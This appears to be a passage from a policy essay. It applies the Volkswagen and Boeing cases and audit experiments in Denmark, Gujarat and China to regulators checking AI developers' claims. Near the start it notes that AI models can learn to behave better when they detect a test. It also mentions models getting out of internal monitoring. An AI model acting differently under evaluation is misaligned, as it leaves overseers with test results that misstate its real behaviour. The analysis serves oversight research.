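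The need for approval also finally made Volkswagen confess. The company held out through a damning study and a year of questions, but confessed when it risked having no new diesel cars to sell. An AI developer can keep selling its model while it argues with officials about an answer. The Commission could threaten to restrict the model under Article 93 of the AI Act, but it would have to justify the restriction, whereas Volkswagen had to justify its own application for approval.

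AI models that behave better when they detect a test resemble Volkswagen's software. But Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to do this, and so left documents and witnesses. A model can learn to do it in training without anyone intending it, and a developer that reports the good results may honestly believe them. The West Virginia researchers could also measure normal use without Volkswagen's help, because anyone can drive a car on a public road. Testers would need the developer's records to see how an AI model behaves in normal use.

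All three falsehoods also left evidence that the companies could not control. WhatsApp had to tell its users about the new feature, Volkswagen's cars emitted pollution on public roads, and investigators could study two Boeing crashes. A false claim about how a developer monitors an internal model may leave no evidence outside the company unless the model gets out.

Boeing's original mistake is probably the one AI developers are most likely to repeat. Its description of MCAS went out of date because engineers changed the software and did not tell the colleagues who dealt with the FAA's training group. AI developers change their models and safeguards much more often, so an answer to a regulator could be wrong within weeks. A ban on false answers does not clearly cover answers that become outdated unless the developer must also correct them. Corrections also have to reach the right officials.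 Boeing's disclosure to the FAA's airworthiness staff never reached the training group, yet the Justice Department cited that disclosure as one reason not to impose an independent monitor on Boeing.

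## Field experiments on honest reporting of taxes and pollution

Cases such as Volkswagen's involve only lies that were discovered. Economists can find others by checking large samples of tax returns and pollution readings, whether or not anyone suspects a false report. They have done this in Denmark, India and China to see how false reporting changes when officials threaten audits, re-check the auditors' work or collect the data themselves.

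### Tax audits in Denmark

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen employees from both halves. It told some that it would certainly audit their next return, and others that it would audit the next returns of half the people in their group.

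In Denmark, employers, banks and other third parties report most income directly to the tax authority. The audits found that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of this income, compared with about 42% of the income that nobody else reported, such as earnings from self-employment.

The letters made people declare more of the income that only they reported, and the letters warning that an audit was certain had the larger effect. They had no effect on income that third parties reported, because people were already declaring nearly all of it. An employee who leaves out wages should expect to be caught, since the tax authority can compare the return with the employer's report. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) attributes low tax evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

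The study randomized the letters and audits but not the type of income people had. People who want to evade tax may choose work that pays cash, which would make third-party reports look more effective than they are. But Kleven and colleagues found that type of income predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics did. The 42% figure is probably too low, because even a thorough audit can miss cash payments.

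### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly environmental audits by auditors they choose and pay. The state regulator can strike off an auditor who files a false report and close a factory that breaks the rules. But officials considered the audits so unreliable that they barely reviewed them. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

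Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover a proper audit.
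- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Across all pollutants, auditors at these factories had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Under the reform, that share fell by 80%, to about 5%.

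Auditors under the old system tended to report readings just below the limit, which made a factory look legal without looking suspiciously clean. The table shows how often readings of particulates, a form of air pollution, fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Independent re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Many auditors under the reform were therefore still understating pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories in the reform than at the others, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

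The factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the reform, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Factories seem to have responded to honest reports only when those reports were likely to lead to punishment.

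The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues also tested the four changes only as a package, so nobody knows which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at factories outside the reform, perhaps because they thought a re-check could happen there too. Two years may be too short to show whether such a system lasts. The researchers warned that the people doing the re-checks could eventually collude with the auditors.

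### Doubling the number of inspections

The same researchers tested a simpler idea in Gujarat, which was to inspect factories more often (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The regulator doubled its inspection rate at some factories and timed the extra visits at random. Officials caught more violations, but the factories only slightly improved their compliance.

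The extra visits mostly went to factories that didn't pollute enough to face a serious penalty. When officials could choose where to go, they inspected half of the factories less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. Yet officials had poor information about which factories were polluting, so better monitoring would have helped them choose which to inspect.

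The results of the two Gujarat experiments are consistent with each other. The random re-checks gave the regulator a new way to tell whether auditors were honest, and dishonest auditors could lose money or future work. The random inspections gave it more evidence of small violations that it was unlikely to punish severely.

### Automatic air monitors in China

Chinese cities used to collect their own air pollution readings and send them to the central government, which did not check them. Clean air could help local officials win promotion, so they had a reason to leave out bad days or understate the readings. In 2012 the central government began connecting monitoring stations to a system that gave it and the public their readings in real time.

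In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, equal to 35% of the average after the change. Satellite measurements of haze showed no such jump, and the instruments for measuring PM10 had stayed the same, so officials had most likely been under-reporting it.

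The results for other pollutants support this. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide did not clearly change. The government judged cities by an index that depended on PM10 more than 90% of the time, so officials had much less to gain by under-reporting the other two. Greenstone and colleagues also estimated the change for each of 74 cities and found a statistically significant increase in 33. Under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities, but was not clearly related to how many local officials had been convicted of corruption.

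This was not a randomised experiment, and some cities chose to switch before their deadline. They might have picked a time of year when the air was getting cleaner, to hide the increase. But in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the increase was even larger, at 57 micrograms.

Real-time data stopped much of the false reporting, but officials still cared about the numbers. In *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used satellite data to compare air near the automatic monitors with air farther away. After automation, pollution within 3 km of a monitor was 3.2% lower than in areas without monitors. Across whole cities, the fall was too small to distinguish from zero. Yang and colleagues found documents from 72 cities describing measures aimed at the areas around monitors, such as limits on traffic and coal. The difference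 between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had previously manipulated their data.

Some under-reporting may also have continued after automation. IFLScience reported on a study by Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann, who compared local governments' readings from 2015 to 2017 with those from monitors at American diplomatic buildings in five Chinese cities. In four of the cities, local stations systematically reported lower levels of fine particles than the American monitors did when pollution was high. Officials could have altered the data or cleaned the air around their own monitors on bad days.

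### Threats, checks and independent data

None of these studies tested a larger fine, so they can't show how people would have responded to one. The Danish letters raised the probability of an audit and left the penalty for evasion unchanged, and the Gujarat reform changed auditors' incentives but not the penalties for polluters. The Gujarat study does show that false reporting can be widespread despite severe penalties when nobody checks the reports, as was the case before the reform.

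A credible threat of a check makes people more honest, even before the check takes place. But in Denmark, independent reports from employers and banks were associated with almost complete honesty about the income they covered, without the tax authority having to send anyone a letter warning of a check. The reports also cost the authority little, because employers and banks already had the records.

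Authorities still need to back independent data with penalties. If the Danish tax authority never acted on mismatches between two reports, people would presumably learn to ignore them. In Gujarat, more truthful audits reduced pollution only at the factories most likely to be punished.

### Applying the results to AI developers

The experiments relied on quantities that two people could measure separately. If an auditor and an engineer sample the same chimney ten days apart, they should get similar numbers on average, and a large, recurring gap suggests dishonesty. Tests of AI models are much harder to repeat, so a regulator that cut an auditor's pay for every mismatch might mainly teach auditors to copy the developer's methods.

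Re-checks, like penalties, would work better for claims about past events, such as whether monitors were running during a test, as long as the regulator defines the terms and the developer keeps the logs. Regulators could start with these claims while researchers work on better ways to measure a model's capabilities.

Few outside parties can also report on AI developers the way Danish employers report their workers' pay. Cloud companies know how much computing power a developer rents, and organisations that agents have hacked know what happened on their own systems, but neither can report whether a safety test was sound. Nor are cloud companies always independent of developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so they could lose money if a regulator restricted those developers' models. A Danish employer normally has much less to gain from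 helping a worker evade tax.

Another difficulty is that there are few advanced AI developers and few organisations that can audit them. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, so the researchers could assign auditors at random and pay them according to how they ranked against each other. AI auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggested that in complex settings an auditor should stay with a company for more than a year, but this gives the two more time to become friendly. The most accurate auditors in Gujarat earned $350 more per audit than the least accurate, far less than an AI auditor might earn by later taking a job at the developer.

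A regulator with only six developers to supervise could still use random checks by sampling their claims. Suppose a developer publishes 200 statements that can be checked against its records, and officials check 40 at random. If ten of the 200 are false, officials have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 20%, even if it is the statement that matters most. Random checks are therefore better at catching a developer that routinely misstates its figures slightly than one that tells a single important lie. To catch a single lie, officials would do better to follow the Gujarat inspectors and concentrate on the claims they have most reason to doubt.

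Yang and colleagues' results illustrate a risk of checking the same things every time. A developer that knows which test the regulator will repeat can improve its model's score on that test without making the model safer elsewhere, much as Chinese cities cleaned the air around their monitors. Varying the tests would make this harder, but it would also make results harder to compare across models.

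No one appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI developers. Six companies are too few to divide into two groups, but a regulator could divide each company's statements. It could randomly choose half of each developer's reporting topics, tell the developer that officials will check those, and later check a sample from both halves. If errors were much rarer in the half developers expected to be checked, the regulator would have direct evidence that checks make developers more accurate, and it could estimate how much to trust statements that nobody checks.
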